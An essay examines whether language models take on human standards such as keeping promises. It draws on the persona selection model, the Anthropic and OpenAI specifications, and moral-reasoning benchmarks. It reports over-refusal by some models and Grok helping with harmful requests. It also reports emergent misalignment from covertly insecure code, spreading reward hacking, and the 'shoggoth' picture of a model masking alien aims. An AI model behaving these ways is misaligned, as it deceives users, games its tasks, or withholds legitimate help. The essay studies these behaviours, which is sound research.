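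A child also has something to lose. It learns what a broken promise is when its father says he will come and it waits for him in vain. Whyman, drawing on Marx and Engels, adds that human beings create new needs whenever they satisfy old ones. People divide up land to grow food, for example, and soon need more land. The need to be reminded about rent arose in a similar way. Nothing comparable seems to happen to a model during training. A reward in training is a number that an algorithm uses to adjust the network, and it would take a separate argument to show that the network needs it.

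Parents hope that their children will eventually be able to criticise what they were taught. McDowell borrows the philosopher Otto Neurath's image of sailors who have to rebuild their ship at sea, and who can replace any plank, but only while standing on the others. Similarly, an adult may use the sense of fairness they learned at home to reject their family's contempt for its neighbours. Every standard a model could use to criticise its training also came from that training, but this does not count against the model, because the same is true of us and our upbringing.

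Someone who decides that a family rule was unfair can begin to live differently, and in time the new way becomes habit. A model may criticize its instructions very well in a conversation, but doing so doesn't change its weights. An agent with memory can keep a note of the criticism, which helps a little. For the criticism to change the model's settled habits, developers normally have to agree with it and retrain the model.

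### What Anthropic and OpenAI are trying to teach

Two AI companies have published documents that partly fit the model of an upbringing. In January 2026 Anthropic published a constitution for its model Claude, a long description of the character and values it wants Claude to have. Anthropic prefers cultivating judgement to relying mainly on rules, and it explains its reasons for most of what it asks. It uses the document in training, and earlier Claude models help produce training material from it for later ones, including sample conversations and rankings of possible answers.

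Anthropic calls Claude a new kind of entity and does not want it to assume that its existence is like a human's. But Anthropic also says that Claude need not feel like an outsider to human civilisation, since humans made it and the record of their thought has shaped it deeply. It adds that Claude need not see humans and AIs as opposing camps.

The claim about origins is true, but it does not establish that Claude shares in human life. A record of human thought can also shape a library catalogue, which has no part in that life. Anthropic is expressing a hope about how Claude will understand itself, and training on the document may help fulfil that hope. A child who is told "you are one of us" belongs partly because the family then treats the child as one of them. Whether Claude belongs would similarly depend on how people treat it and what it does among them, as well as on the sentence in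 its constitution.

Anthropic acknowledges that training Claude on the constitution influences whether Claude endorses it, so the company does not treat that endorsement as strong evidence that the document is right. It also asks Claude models for comments on the text and says that their disagreement could change its decisions. This gives Claude some part in correcting Anthropic, though Anthropic decides what to do with the comments.

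Claude may act on its own criticism only within limits. Anthropic asks it to give very high priority to not undermining human oversight, even when its other values seem to conflict with this. Claude may object openly or decline to help, but it should not deceive or sabotage the people overseeing it. Anthropic's reason is that training is imperfect, and a model with bad values might not know it. The values it uses to judge its other values may themselves be bad. A model can still reflect, because one can question an order without disobeying it. But unlike a grown-up child, Claude is not free to act on all its conclusions, although Anthropic says it intends to allow more autonomy as trust increases.

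OpenAI moved in a similar direction with *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026). It reorganised the Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Faithfulness is the foundation. Models should serve what people value, within firm boundaries OpenAI sets, and should ordinarily treat instructions as the clearest sign of what that is. OpenAI also dropped much of its detailed guidance on style. It argues that more capable models need judgement for situations their instructions don't cover, and it is exploring how to train them to understand why the principles matter.

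This aim resembles Aristotle's account of moral education. As Schuringa explains, Aristotle thought that learners start by practising the right actions, then gradually become able to say *why* they are right and come to want to do them. But Aristotle also noticed that beginners in a subject can string its propositions together in good order before they know them. The propositions have to become second nature, which takes time. A language model that is taught reasons can similarly learn to produce the explanation as more text, without knowing what it explains.

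The two companies also differ over what a model's second nature would consist of. OpenAI bases it on faithfulness to what people intend, which suits an assistant, whose role is to serve other people's ends. Anthropic describes something closer to a character of the model's own, with oversight as a safeguard. Both approaches should produce the reminder on Friday, but the explanations might differ. OpenAI's might be that the user wants the reminder, and Anthropic's that Claude owes it to the user after promising it.

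### What would show more than conditioning

A trained dog rolls over on command because rolling over used to bring a reward, and it cannot ask what the command is for. Conditioning of this kind ties a response to a cue. If a model has learned the reason for a response, it should act on that reason even when the cue would prompt something else. Suppose a model has been reminding a user to pay the rent, and the user's bank starts paying it automatically. A model that has learned only to send reminders will go on sending them. A model that grasps why the user wanted them might check on Friday that the payment has gone through. This is a very small version of what Plenty Coups did when he found a new way to do what mattered after the old way had lost its point.

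A single success of this kind is weak evidence, since the training data may have contained something similar. For a better test, developers could further train several copies of a model on the same examples of assistants keeping promises, but give each copy a different explanation. One copy learns that users rely on what an assistant has told them. Another learns that reminders keep customers subscribed. A third gets an irrelevant passage of the same length. The developers then test each copy with a user who has a reminder due on Friday but cancels the service on Thursday. If the first copy helps the user set an alarm elsewhere and the second doesn't, the content of the explanations has affected their behavior, since the examples were the same. If all three behave alike, the explanations probably had no effect.

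The comparison would show that the model can take up a reason, but not that the reason is a good one. The copy whose reason concerns subscriptions would pass as well as the other. It would have acquired something like a vice, which differs from a trick taught to a dog because it involves acting for a reason.

The right kind of criticism would be harder to explain as conditioning. Training can produce polite disagreement, so it would be more telling if a model found a real conflict between two of its own principles that its developers had missed, explained which should give way, and then acted consistently with that answer in cases nobody had discussed with it. It should also be willing to give up the answer when somebody showed it a mistake. McDowell mentions a mathematician who feels compelled by a proof and then sees, on reflection, that it does not work. A model that had learned only to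 insist on its principles, or only to abandon them under pressure, could not correct itself in this way.

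## What predicting human text can and cannot carry over

Post-training has to work with what the base model has already learned. How much of human practical reason an assistant can acquire therefore depends on what a network learns about promises when trained only to predict the next piece of text.

### The score that pretraining improves

Pretraining improves the network's predictions by reducing one number, the loss. *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (2026) defines the loss as the average, over the training text, of

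−log *p*(next token | preceding text)

A token is a word or part of a word, and *p* is the probability that the network assigned to the token that actually came next. The probabilities of all the tokens in the network's vocabulary add up to 1, so raising one token's probability means lowering others. The minus sign and the logarithm turn *p* into a penalty, measured in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. The penalty is zero when *p* is 1, 0.69 when it is one half, and 4.61 when it is one in a hundred. Because the loss is an average, a single odd sentence hardly affects it, but a pattern that recurs in millions of documents does.

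Take an invented example. A man promises to help his mother move house and goes fishing instead. The story continues, "His sister said he was". Suppose that in such stories the next word is "wrong" 60% of the time, "selfish" 30% and "right" 10%. A network that gives the words exactly these probabilities has an expected loss of

0.6 × 0.51 + 0.3 × 1.20 + 0.1 × 2.30 ≈ 0.90 nats

A network that ignores the promise and guesses evenly has an expected loss of about 1.10. The table adds two other networks.

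| The network's guess | "wrong" | "selfish" | "right" | Expected loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches what sisters say | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Ignores the promise | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.10 |
| Has the norm upside down | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 1.79 |
| Is almost sure of "wrong" | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.85 |

No network can get its expected loss below 0.90 nats in this example, because the sisters themselves vary. *Foundation-Preserving Optimization in Generalized Eigenspace* (2026) proves the general result that expected loss equals the entropy of the text, which measures how unpredictable it is, plus a term for how far the network's probabilities diverge from the true ones. For the even guess, this divergence term is 0.20 nats.

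To predict these stories well, the network has to register whether the man kept his promise. It could remove some of the 0.20 just by learning that sisters in stories tend to criticise their brothers, but it would then do badly on stories in which he turns up to help. To improve further, it also has to register whether he had an excuse, since few sisters would call him selfish if he had been in hospital. Training therefore rewards the network for tracking the norm.

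Training rewards the network for predicting how people apply a norm, including how often they disagree about it, rather than for applying the norm strictly. In the table, the network that assigns a very high probability to the sister saying "wrong" does slightly worse than the one that has the norm reversed.

The training loss and limited memory together push a language model to learn the norm of keeping promises. *Tracing LLM Behavior* points out that if the network could represent any function, it would get the lowest loss on the training text by reproducing how often each word followed each exact run of words. Most long passages occur only once, so a network with unlimited memory could reach that minimum by storing everything, without learning anything about promises. Real networks memorise some passages, but Millière and Buckner cite evidence that this capacity is limited. A network with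 limited memory has to treat many differently worded stories alike, and one useful way to group them is by whether somebody broke a promise.

### The swindler's letters

Suppose the training text also includes the letters of a swindler who promises every week to repay a widow by Friday. One letter reads "The money I promised you is", and the next word is "delayed". A network that gives "delayed" a probability of 0.9 has a loss of 0.11 nats on that word, while one that predicts what an honest man would write, and gives "delayed" a probability of 0.05, has a loss of 3.00 nats. Training to reduce this loss makes the network good at predicting the swindler, just as it made the network sensitive to the sister's judgement.

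To predict what a swindler will say to a widow he owes money, a network needs a detailed model of promises, including which excuses would justify a delay and how much shame would make him believable. But the training loss doesn't depend on whether anyone keeps a promise. The text is already written, so the network's prediction doesn't change what comes next in it, including whether the widow gets her money.

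Franke, in *Wittgenstein says*, imagines that human beings had developed language to minimise a language model's training loss. People who wanted only to make the next word predictable, and preferred not to waste effort, would say nothing or repeat the same word for ever. They would have no use for sharing information, greeting one another or making promises. Franke concludes that a model trained on this objective does not make promises even if it produces the words. Further training to be helpful changes this "only a bit", because being a helpful assistant is only one of many things people do with language.

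The thought experiment shows that the training objective is not one of the purposes for which people use language. It shows less about what a network learns, because the people who wrote the text had purposes of their own, and a network that predicted silence would do badly at predicting a love letter. Millière and Buckner warn against a "redescription fallacy", the inference that because developers pretrained a model to predict tokens, predicting tokens is all it does. If a model does respond to promises as reasons, either pretraining produced this as a by-product or post-training added it.

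Franke also proposes testing whether a model can keep silent at the right moment. ChatGPT failed this test, but a chat product replies to every message, so the failure may be due to the product as much as the model. An agent that finds the rent already paid on Friday and sends no reminder has passed the test in a small way.

### Why human standards might come over

The argument that prediction carries over human standards starts from the fact that people in stories, letters and court reports act on what they take to be reasons, and others criticise them for it. To predict such text, a network needs some model of what counts as a reason for these people. Similarly, Marks, Lindsey and Olah point out in *The Persona Selection Model* (2026) that a network needs the procedure for long multiplication to continue the worked solution of 347 × 28.

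Marks and colleagues also give a story completed by a Claude base model. Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a senior job, not knowing that he has wanted the same job for years. David gives her a lukewarm reference. The researchers say that this completion requires modelling what Linda and David believe, intend and want. It also seems to require some grasp of the standards of friendship. A lukewarm reference lets David fail a friend without openly refusing her, and the story makes little sense to anyone who can't see that this is shabby.

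The next step in the argument is that the network could have got its concept of a reason only from us. It has no instincts that might compete with what it learned, and nobody trained it on the writings of another species. If it has a concept of a reason, that concept is presumably ours, or a damaged copy of ours.

Millière and Buckner describe a theory on which a concept gets its meaning from its role among other concepts, so a word like "justice" can be meaningful even though there is nothing to point at. Promising suits this argument unusually well, because much of what there is to know about it is how it relates to other concepts, such as obligation and consent. Someone who makes a promise owes the act unless the other person releases them, and a promise made at gunpoint may not count. These rules appear repeatedly in human text, in a way that the sound of an oboe does not.

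A language model may copy human practices less accurately than the argument suggests. Researchers trained a small model called Othello-GPT only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. They could read the board position from its internal activity, and when they altered that activity to "flip" a square, the model predicted moves that were legal for the altered board. So a model trained to predict text can also learn about what the text describes. But Millière and Buckner report later work suggesting that Othello-GPT relies on many local rules of thumb, some of which conflict, rather than one consistent procedure. A language model might likewise get most promises right using many small rules, such as that apologies follow missed appointments, and go wrong where no rule fits.

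Millière and Buckner also suggest that correlations learned from text might only simulate the role of a concept, without its "normative force", and better rules would not remove this doubt. The network may predict that people will blame the man who went fishing, but that doesn't settle whether anything in the network treats his promise as one he ought to have kept.

### Why it might be only the surface

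Durt, Froese and Fuchs, in *Large Language Models and the Patterns of Human Language Use*, defend a different explanation of why the models write so convincingly. They asked GPT-3, an early model, whether it had had any strange or unfamiliar experiences, a question taken from a survey about the Covid pandemic. Its answer described feeling more anxious and having intrusive thoughts about the virus. Readers can easily sympathise with the answer, but it did not report anyone's actual experiences.

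Durt and colleagues argue that a model can carry over the patterns in what people write. These patterns form because people rely on phrases others have used before when they try to put an experience into words. A model captures what the paper calls the "statistical contours" of people making sense of things, and recombines the pieces. Durt and colleagues compare language to a glove that many hands have shaped. A model moves the glove electronically, without the living hand that a speaker puts inside it.

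Apologies like "I know I promised, and I'm so sorry, something came up" are worded as they are because many people have had to face someone they had let down. A language model can produce the same sentence without having faced anyone. This fits Fuchs's view that higher mental functions depend on the feeling of being alive.

Text contains detailed information about what is at stake in a broken promise, for example in novels and letters. But pretraining puts nothing at stake for the network, just as reading about a debt does not put the reader in debt. This matters only if responding to a reason requires having something at stake. It may not, since a judge can decide fairly which of two strangers broke a contract without gaining or losing anything. But the judge has relied on other people's promises all her life, and it is hard to say how much her judgement depends on that.

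In *The Meaning of Context and Co-text for Human Understanding*, Durt distinguishes co-text, which is the text around a word, from context in the full sense, which includes the situation, the speaker's purposes and the world they live in. Models have only co-text. The linguist Christopher Manning says that a person who has never seen or heard a shehnai still learns something about the word when told that it is like an Indian oboe. Durt replies that this helps only because the person already knows what some of the other words mean, and knew a world of people and things before learning any words. A network starts with no such knowledge, and every definition leads it only to more words.

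Durt adds that sensors and motors would not help, since they would only give the model more data to relate to other data. This goes too far, because one could also describe the human brain as only receiving nerve signals and relating them to each other. If people reach the world through such signals, receiving only data doesn't show that a model can't. Durt also claims, more modestly and more plausibly, that co-text can make up for a surprising amount of missing context, because what people wrote reflects their situations. For the rent reminder, the lease, the calendar and the user's messages may supply nearly everything the assistant needs.

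Durt and colleagues also point to clichés in what models write. When a Google engineer asked the model LaMDA what it was afraid of, it described a deep fear of being shut down, much as the computer HAL does in the film *2001*. The engineer took this as a sign of feeling, but it is far better explained as a cliché. We should therefore be wary when an assistant writes movingly about how much its promises mean to it.

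But a cliché can still bind the person who says it. Durt and colleagues admit that much human speech is mindless repetition. Couples at a wedding often repeat their vows after somebody else, phrase by phrase. The vows still count even though the couple did not write them, and how the couple behave afterwards matters most. The arguments from patterns and clichés therefore count strongly against reading an experience into the model's words, but less strongly against the idea that a human standard could steer what the model does.

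### Many characters, one assistant

A base model has no settled behaviour that a standard could guide. It continues the sister's remarks and the swindler's letters equally well. Marks and colleagues offer a theory, the persona selection model, of how such a model becomes an assistant with fairly stable habits. They don't claim to have invented the idea, which several earlier writers had proposed in some form.

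According to the theory, a network learns during pretraining to simulate a huge range of characters, including real people, fictional people and fictional robots. Post-training then selects and refines one of them, which Marks and colleagues call the Assistant. Each training example is evidence about what the Assistant is like, so when developers reward a reply, the theory predicts that the Assistant will become more like the sort of character who would have given it.

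Suppose, as an invented example, that the network starts out giving equal probability to a conscientious Assistant and a glib one. A user asks for a reminder, but the Assistant has no scheduler. The conscientious character would admit 80% of the time that it can't send one, and the glib character only 10% of the time. If the developers reward the admission, the probability of the conscientious character rises, by Bayes' rule, from 0.5 to 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.05), or about 0.89. The Assistant should then become more honest about other things too, even though the rewarded answer was only about a reminder. Marks and colleagues think it is somewhat too strong to say that post-training only does this kind of updating, because it also creates some internal features that the base model lacked.

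Other work fits the general picture. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that internal directions for character traits form early in pretraining and still steer the finished assistant. *Story Imprinting* (2026) found that assistants absorb traits from human characters in stories that never mention an assistant. Anthropic's short introduction to the theory, *Persona selection model*, says that human-like behaviour seems to be the default and that the company would not know how to train an assistant that lacked it.

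A model's default behavior is sometimes too human. A Claude model running a vending machine business told a customer that it would deliver the goods "in person" and that it was wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. It seems to have copied this promise from human text, where the person making it has a body. If the theory is right, the network was simulating a helpful shopkeeper.

One weakness of the theory is that a single behaviour can suggest several characters. An assistant trained on conversations in which it forgot its reminders might become a liar, a scatterbrain or an overworked clerk. Anyone who waits to see which character appears can always say afterwards that it was the likeliest. The theory is more useful when somebody works out in advance which characters are associated with the behaviour in the training text.

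### The network's standards or the character's

If the theory is right, the question "Does it have human standards?" could be about the network or the Assistant. Marks and colleagues think it is risky to attribute beliefs and goals to the network but sensible to attribute them to the Assistant, as readers do with Linda and David. A novelist can write an honest character without being honest, and the same network can produce both a scrupulous Assistant and a swindler.

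Fictional characters don't usually owe anybody anything, however. David's lukewarm reference for Linda harms nobody, because Linda doesn't exist. But the Assistant's users are real people whom it can harm, and an agent with tools can act in the real world. Being a character therefore doesn't make its promises fictional.

Marks and colleagues describe several possibilities for how much of an assistant's behaviour the character explains, without choosing between them. Each leads to a different account of what happens to the promise on Friday.

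- **The operating system.** The network only runs the simulation and has no aims of its own. If the Assistant is someone who keeps promises, the reminder goes out for that reason, and the standard at work is the character's.
- **The shoggoth.** The name comes from a monster in horror fiction. The network has alien aims and plays the Assistant as a mask. It sends the reminder only while the act serves those aims, and knowing the Assistant's character would not tell us when it will stop.
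- **The router.** A simple mechanism chooses which character to simulate, perhaps whichever one keeps the user talking. A sincere character could make the promise on Monday, and another who knows nothing about it could answer on Friday. The user gets no reminder, though neither character has lied.
- **The narrative.** The network simulates a whole story with the Assistant in it, and the story may take a bad turn that the Assistant never planned. Promises are a particular worry here, since novelists seldom bother to mention a promise that everybody goes on to keep.

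The router is the most difficult of these for anyone who wants to know whose standards apply. Marks and colleagues illustrate it with a network that can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train the network to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. It could do this by making Alice lie, or by switching to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. Bob would be honest in saying he doesn't know, so a check on each character's honesty would find nothing wrong, even though the switch would mislead the user.

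Marks and colleagues give two main reasons to expect the character to explain most of the behaviour. Post-training may mostly draw out abilities that the network already has, and reusing a ready-made character is an easy way to produce what post-training rewards. They compare this reuse to how evolution turned one set of forelimb bones into wings, flippers and arms. But networks trained from scratch can reach a superhuman level at chess and Go by trial and error, so a network can acquire goal-directed behaviour without a human character. More post-training gives it more opportunity to do so. Developers greatly increased post-training during 2025. As of February 2026, Marks and colleagues had not noticed the theory's predictions of behaviour getting worse, but they thought this could happen later.

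Marks and colleagues also report a sign that post-training affects more than the Assistant's own lines. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 writes the user's side of a conversation, it tends to make a coin toss come out in favour of the task Claude prefers. The network may have taken on the Assistant's preferences, or those preferences may just carry over to every character it simulates. They do not think the evidence shows which explanation is right.

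### Representing, voicing and being guided

The arguments for and against the transfer of human standards are partly about different things. A model might have any of these:

- A *representation* of a standard is an internal state that keeps track of what the standard requires, for example whether somebody still owes the act they promised.
- A *disposition to voice* a standard is a settled tendency to state it, to appeal to it and to blame people who ignore it.
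- *Guidance* by a standard means that what the standard requires makes a difference to what the model does when the standard applies to it.

People can voice a standard, represent it, or be guided by it without doing all three. A small child may say that promises must be kept before knowing what a promise is. A farmer who has never missed a debt payment may be guided by the standard and be embarrassed to hear anyone talk about it. A swindler represents the standard in detail and voices it well, but it does not guide him as it guides the farmer. Surface imitation is voicing a standard without being guided by it, so evidence that a model understands promises very well does not rule out surface imitation.

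Millière and Buckner describe two conditions that help make the difference testable. An internal state represents something only if it carries information about that thing and the model uses the information. For example, when a model continues "The keys to the cabinet" with "are", researchers should be able to read off from an internal state that the subject is plural, and erasing that information should disrupt the model's choice of verb. Researchers could similarly look for a state that records whether a promise is outstanding. If altering it changed only what the model wrote about other people's promises, the model would be using the state for voicing. If altering it also changed whether the model set its own user's reminder, that would be evidence of guidance.

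A language model does everything by producing text, including making requests to a scheduler, so the difference between voicing a standard and being guided by it is not the difference between words and deeds. One requirement of promising is not to promise what one can't do, and an assistant without a scheduler may be guided by that requirement when it replies "I can't remind you on Friday."

Two papers already give some reason to expect that the three may not match in models. *Consistent but Biased* (2026) cites studies in which models' descriptions of their personality traits did not match their behaviour. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) found that pretraining can give a character the values its developers want, but those values had little effect on behaviour until post-training.

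Training a network to predict human text strongly rewards it for representing the standard of keeping promises, and for expressing that standard whenever the character who is speaking would. It doesn't directly reward the network for being guided by the standard. The network could still be guided by it through the character it simulates, because an accurate simulation of an honest Assistant with access to a scheduler would have to use the scheduler to keep its promises. But an accurate simulation of an honest person also gives in to the temptations that person would, and in human writing even honest people break promises when keeping them becomes hard enough.

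## Testing whether a model follows a standard or only voices it

A model that only voices the standard of keeping promises can answer most exam questions about promises as well as a model guided by it. Haas and colleagues, writing in *Nature* in February 2026, call this the facsimile problem, in which a right answer to a moral question may only imitate moral reasoning. Joshua May, a philosopher and co-author of the paper, distinguishes moral performance, which is giving morally appropriate answers, from moral competence, which is giving them because of morally relevant considerations (UAB Reporter, 2026).

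A model could have May's competence as an adviser and still not keep its own promises. It might advise a user, for the right reasons, to honour a promise to a landlord, and then fail to send a reminder it had promised that user. Researchers therefore need to separate evidence about a model's answers from evidence about what it does with its tools. Most published tests are about answers.

### Questions the model has not met before

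Psychologists and philosophers wrote the familiar moral tests for people, often to expose human biases. Language models have been trained on those tests and on the answers and commentary, so a high score proves little. Haas and colleagues therefore want adversarial questions, which are new to the model and designed so that the answer people seem to want is wrong.

In their example, a father turns out to be his child's half-brother because of artificial insemination. This can happen if a man cannot have children and his own father donates the sperm. The family tree looks like the result of incest, and a model that has learned which words go with incest may condemn the arrangement for that reason. That objection is mistaken because nobody has had sex with a relative, though there may be other objections.

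A question about promises could test this. A user says, "I promised my sister I'd be at her wedding on Saturday. She called it off last week. Is it wrong to go to the beach instead?" The wording resembles a case of breaking a promise, but the promise lapsed when the wedding was called off. A model that scolds the user has only matched the words. Passing is weaker evidence than failing, because a model that passes may have understood the case or may have seen a similar one in training.

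The paper also calls for tests of whether the right considerations are driving the answer. People usually disapprove of lying to one's spouse, but not if the lie protects a surprise party. Nobody thinks that lying is more acceptable on a Monday than on a Tuesday. Testers should vary the details of a single question, including both morally relevant and irrelevant ones, and see which changes affect the answer. Varying the day would immediately expose Parfit's man who is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays. The rent reminder should depend on whether the user has already paid, but not on the user's name.

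The test needs to check both that a model's answer changes when relevant details change and that it stays the same when irrelevant ones do. A model that always outputs "keep your promise" would pass the second check but fail the first.

The simplest way to vary something irrelevant is to reword a question without changing its content, and models have done badly on this test. Haas and colleagues cite a case in which models gave substantially different, sometimes opposite, answers to identical questions depending on whether they had to pick from a list or reply briefly in their own words. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, cite earlier work by Albrecht and colleagues, who reversed models' moral verdicts by rewording a case while keeping its moral content. These results are some evidence of surface imitation, at least for the questions affected, because the wording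 or format of a question is no reason for or against keeping a promise. They don't show that the models have no standard at all, since people's survey answers also shift with the wording and we don't conclude that people have no views.

Better questions can't remove the need for somebody to decide which details are relevant, and Haas and colleagues accept that this varies between cultures and areas of life. In some places, a promise to a cousin may count for more than a signed contract with a stranger. A model that ranks them this way could be right by one society's standard and wrong by another's. May does not believe that current systems have moral competence, though he thinks future ones might.

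### Picking out what matters

Most moral test cases are short and contain little except the facts that matter, so whoever wrote the case has already picked out those facts for the model. Kilov and colleagues point out that when we see an injured person in the street, we notice the injury and ignore the day of the week and the person's clothes. They ran two experiments to test whether models can do this too.

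The first study used 12 cases from published collections. Six models (GPT-4o, o1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3.3, DeepSeek V3 and Gemini 1.5 Flash) and 22 members of the public answered questions about each case: which features mattered, how much and why, what the right conclusion was, and what further information would help. Another 590 people then compared the answers in pairs and chose the better one on each point.

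No model did significantly worse than the human answers on any of the five points. GPT-4o did best at picking out the relevant features, with a modest lead of 0.33 in log-odds, meaning that judges would prefer its answer to the human one about 58% of the time. However, the researchers had selected the best of the four to six human answers to each case, so the models were compared with better answers than a typical member of the public would give.

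For the second experiment, the researchers took 12 cases from an unpublished collection, so no model could have been trained on them. They removed morally loaded words that might reveal the answer and deliberately left in irrelevant details. They also added answers from professional philosophers. This time several of the models were significantly worse than people at identifying what mattered.

The reversal suggests surface imitation, since the models did well only when the answer was in effect highlighted. But the second set of cases was both new and noisy, so the models may have done worse because they couldn't rely on familiar examples or because the irrelevant details misled them. There were also only twelve cases, and the models date from early 2025 or before.

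Seth Lazar, who worked on that study, has since run a larger one with colleagues, which he describes in the essay *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* The team generated more than 4,000 cases across many areas of life, kept the best 1,000, and asked models to list the morally relevant features of each. They then added distractions to the same cases: irrelevant facts, a surrounding chat transcript, or details chosen to divert attention. Lazar reports that the capable models named much the same features as before, but the distractions completely disrupted the answers of a very small model with half a billion parameters.

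This is better evidence about clutter than the earlier comparison, because only the clutter changes and the case stays the same. It favours the view that the models follow a standard, since a model that relied on the general run of words in a passage should have changed its answers when most of the words were about something else. But the researchers compared each model's answers with its own answers to the clean version, so a model that overlooked the same important fact both times would look steady. Lazar allows that the test may have become too easy to tell good models apart. He notes elsewhere in the essay that whoever reduces a real situation to a few hundred words has already done most of the work of picking out what matters. An agent looking after somebody's rent has to do that work itself, in an inbox where the message that matters may be the landlord's third, underneath a newsletter.

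### Marking the reasoning as well as the verdict

Decent people can disagree about a hard case, so a model can't be graded on its verdict alone. *MOREBENCH* (2025) grades the reasoning instead. It contains 1,000 scenarios, and 53 experts in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for judging what a model writes about them. In about three fifths of the scenarios, the model advises a person, such as someone whose friend has kindly cooked them an unappealing meal. In the rest, the model has to make the decision itself, for example as a research agent that could get scarce medicine to sick children by bending the reporting rules.

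Each scenario has at least 20 criteria. A criterion might be that the answer notices a particular interest, explains how two considerations bear on each other, or avoids recommending something illegal. The experts weighted each criterion from −3, for a critically harmful feature, to +3, for a critically important one. Another model checks which criteria an answer meets. To check that the marking didn't favour one side of a dilemma, the researchers had experts write good arguments for opposite conclusions in 30 cases. The two sets averaged 0.53 and 0.55 out of 1, and the difference was not significant.

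Lazar reports that the best models scored around 60–70%, and *MOREBENCH* concludes that moral reasoning is still lacking in leading models. Lazar objects that nobody knows how good 60% is without a human score to compare it with. The expert arguments offer a rough comparison. Good answers by trained philosophers got little more than half marks, but they were only about 500 words long, and longer answers have more chances to meet a criterion.

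Lazar's group also asked models to write their own criteria from the instructions the experts had received. Under the benchmark's own scoring method, the models then scored as high as 89%. The models' original scores also rose when the group clarified ambiguous criteria in the human lists, so part of their apparent weakness came from the marking.

This suggests that the models *represent* much of what matters in a moral case. It's less clear whether those considerations guide their answers. *MOREBENCH* mainly scores the thinking trace, the text a model writes before its final answer. A trace may be the reasoning that led to the answer, or it may just be writing in the style of someone who reasons carefully. For models whose makers keep the trace private, the researchers often had only a summary generated afterwards.

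A smaller part of the benchmark suggests the opposite. On 150 scenarios, the researchers asked models to reason within five well-known moral theories. The models favored some of these, such as Jeremy Bentham's utilitarianism and Immanuel Kant's ethics of duty, which the researchers think may be a side effect of popular training methods. Few people live by either theory, but many textbooks begin with them. A model that favors these theories may have learned how people write about standards somewhat better than how they apply them.

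### When the judgements have to fit together

A hundred verdicts that make sense together are harder to produce than a respectable argument for a single verdict, which is easy to find in almost any case. Lazar thinks this coherence is what current models most lack.

He tested it with two colleagues by building 100 "ladders", each made of seven versions of a statement that get steadily better or worse in one respect. In an invented example, an assistant forgets a promise and the user loses ten minutes, an hour, a day, and so on up to losing their flat. The models could put the rungs in the expected order with about 97% accuracy. The researchers then made them choose 20 times between each rung and an unrelated statement, such as a museum closing. A consistent model should choose the loss of ten minutes over the museum closing at least as often as it chooses the loss of an hour.

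The best models scored between 70% and 80% for keeping to this pattern, and a base model, GLM 4.5 Base, scored 10%. Some of the lapses may be due to chance, because 20 choices is a small sample when two rungs are close together. Even so, the gap between 97% and 80% is what one would expect if a model could state an ordering without always using it. The difference from the base model suggests that much of the coherence in the judgements comes from post-training. Lazar suspects that models are more coherent on subjects close to what developers trained the assistant on, and that further from those subjects they revert to an inconsistent mix of characters, but he has not yet tested this.

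Another of his studies comes closer to conduct by looking at what models do for users. He and two colleagues collected cases where someone wants help getting round a rule that is unjust, absurd, or imposed by people with no right to impose it, and where helping would hurt nobody. For example, a tenant might ask how to get round a landlord's ban on discussing the rent with neighbours. They also included control cases in which a model would be right to refuse.

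OpenAI's GPT models refused at nearly the same high rate in every condition. xAI's Grok was just as undiscriminating, but it erred toward helping, even with many plainly harmful requests. Claude and Gemini were noticeably better at telling good reasons for refusing from bad ones. Lazar attributes the failures to post-training rather than a lack of ability.

This applies the relevant-detail test to an action. A model that refuses whether or not the rule has any authority is responding to the mere presence of a rule, much as a dog rolls over on command. Only the models whose refusals depend on the case show any sign of taking the rule's purpose into account.

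### What spreads when training is narrow

Researchers can also change a model and see what else changes. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025) and a 2026 paper in *Nature*, Betley and colleagues trained models on examples in which an assistant gives users insecure code without telling them. Afterwards the models also misbehaved in conversations unrelated to programming.

The control is the most informative part of the experiment. In another set of examples, the assistant wrote the same sort of insecure code, but the user had asked for it for a computer security class. Training on those examples did not produce the wider misconduct, so insecure code alone does not explain it. The network must have responded to the difference between betraying someone who trusts you and giving them what they asked for, which is very close to the difference between breaking a promise and being released from it.

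*Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* describes 8,993 tasks in which a model can get a high score without doing what the task was meant to achieve. After training on cheats that did only minor harm, a model also cheated far more often on serious tasks.

Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas*, asked whether good conduct spreads in the same way. They started from Mistral 7B, a small open model from 2023, and trained it to be helpful and nothing else. More than 90% of its replies to harmful requests were unsafe. They then wrote four short constitutions:

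- a consequentialist one, on which the right act is the one with the best outcome;
- a deontological one, based on Kant, with duties that hold whatever the outcome;
- one based on Aristotle's virtues;
- a "subordinate" one, for an agent whose goals and limits come from human beings.

For each constitution, a much larger model criticised and rewrote unsafe replies in line with the text. The small model then trained on 500 ordinary helpful answers and 500 rewritten replies to harmful requests. In the broad version, those requests covered every category of harm, from weapons to misinformation. In the narrow versions, they were all about harassment or all about illegal acts. The researchers also filtered out overlaps, so the harassment set contained nothing about weapons and the illegal acts set nothing about misinformation.

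All the narrow models became much safer, even in categories left out of their training. The least safe of them still gave harmful replies about 56 percentage points less often than the original model. Their ranking did change on refusing to spread misinformation. Broadly trained models did about equally well under the first three constitutions, but among the narrow models the consequentialist one did worse than the deontological and virtue-based ones.

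To check whether the models had just learned to refuse anything that sounds nasty, Del Pinal and colleagues gave them 360 statements and asked whether each was something they would say. One statement was about having a duty to follow moral rules without considering the consequences. Consequentialist training made models agree more with consequentialist statements and less with deontological ones, and deontological training had the opposite effect. This happened even in the narrow models, which had only learned to turn down requests for harassment or for help with crime. The subordinate models matched their constitution less clearly, and the original model already tended to agree with the virtue statements, so those two cases are weaker evidence.

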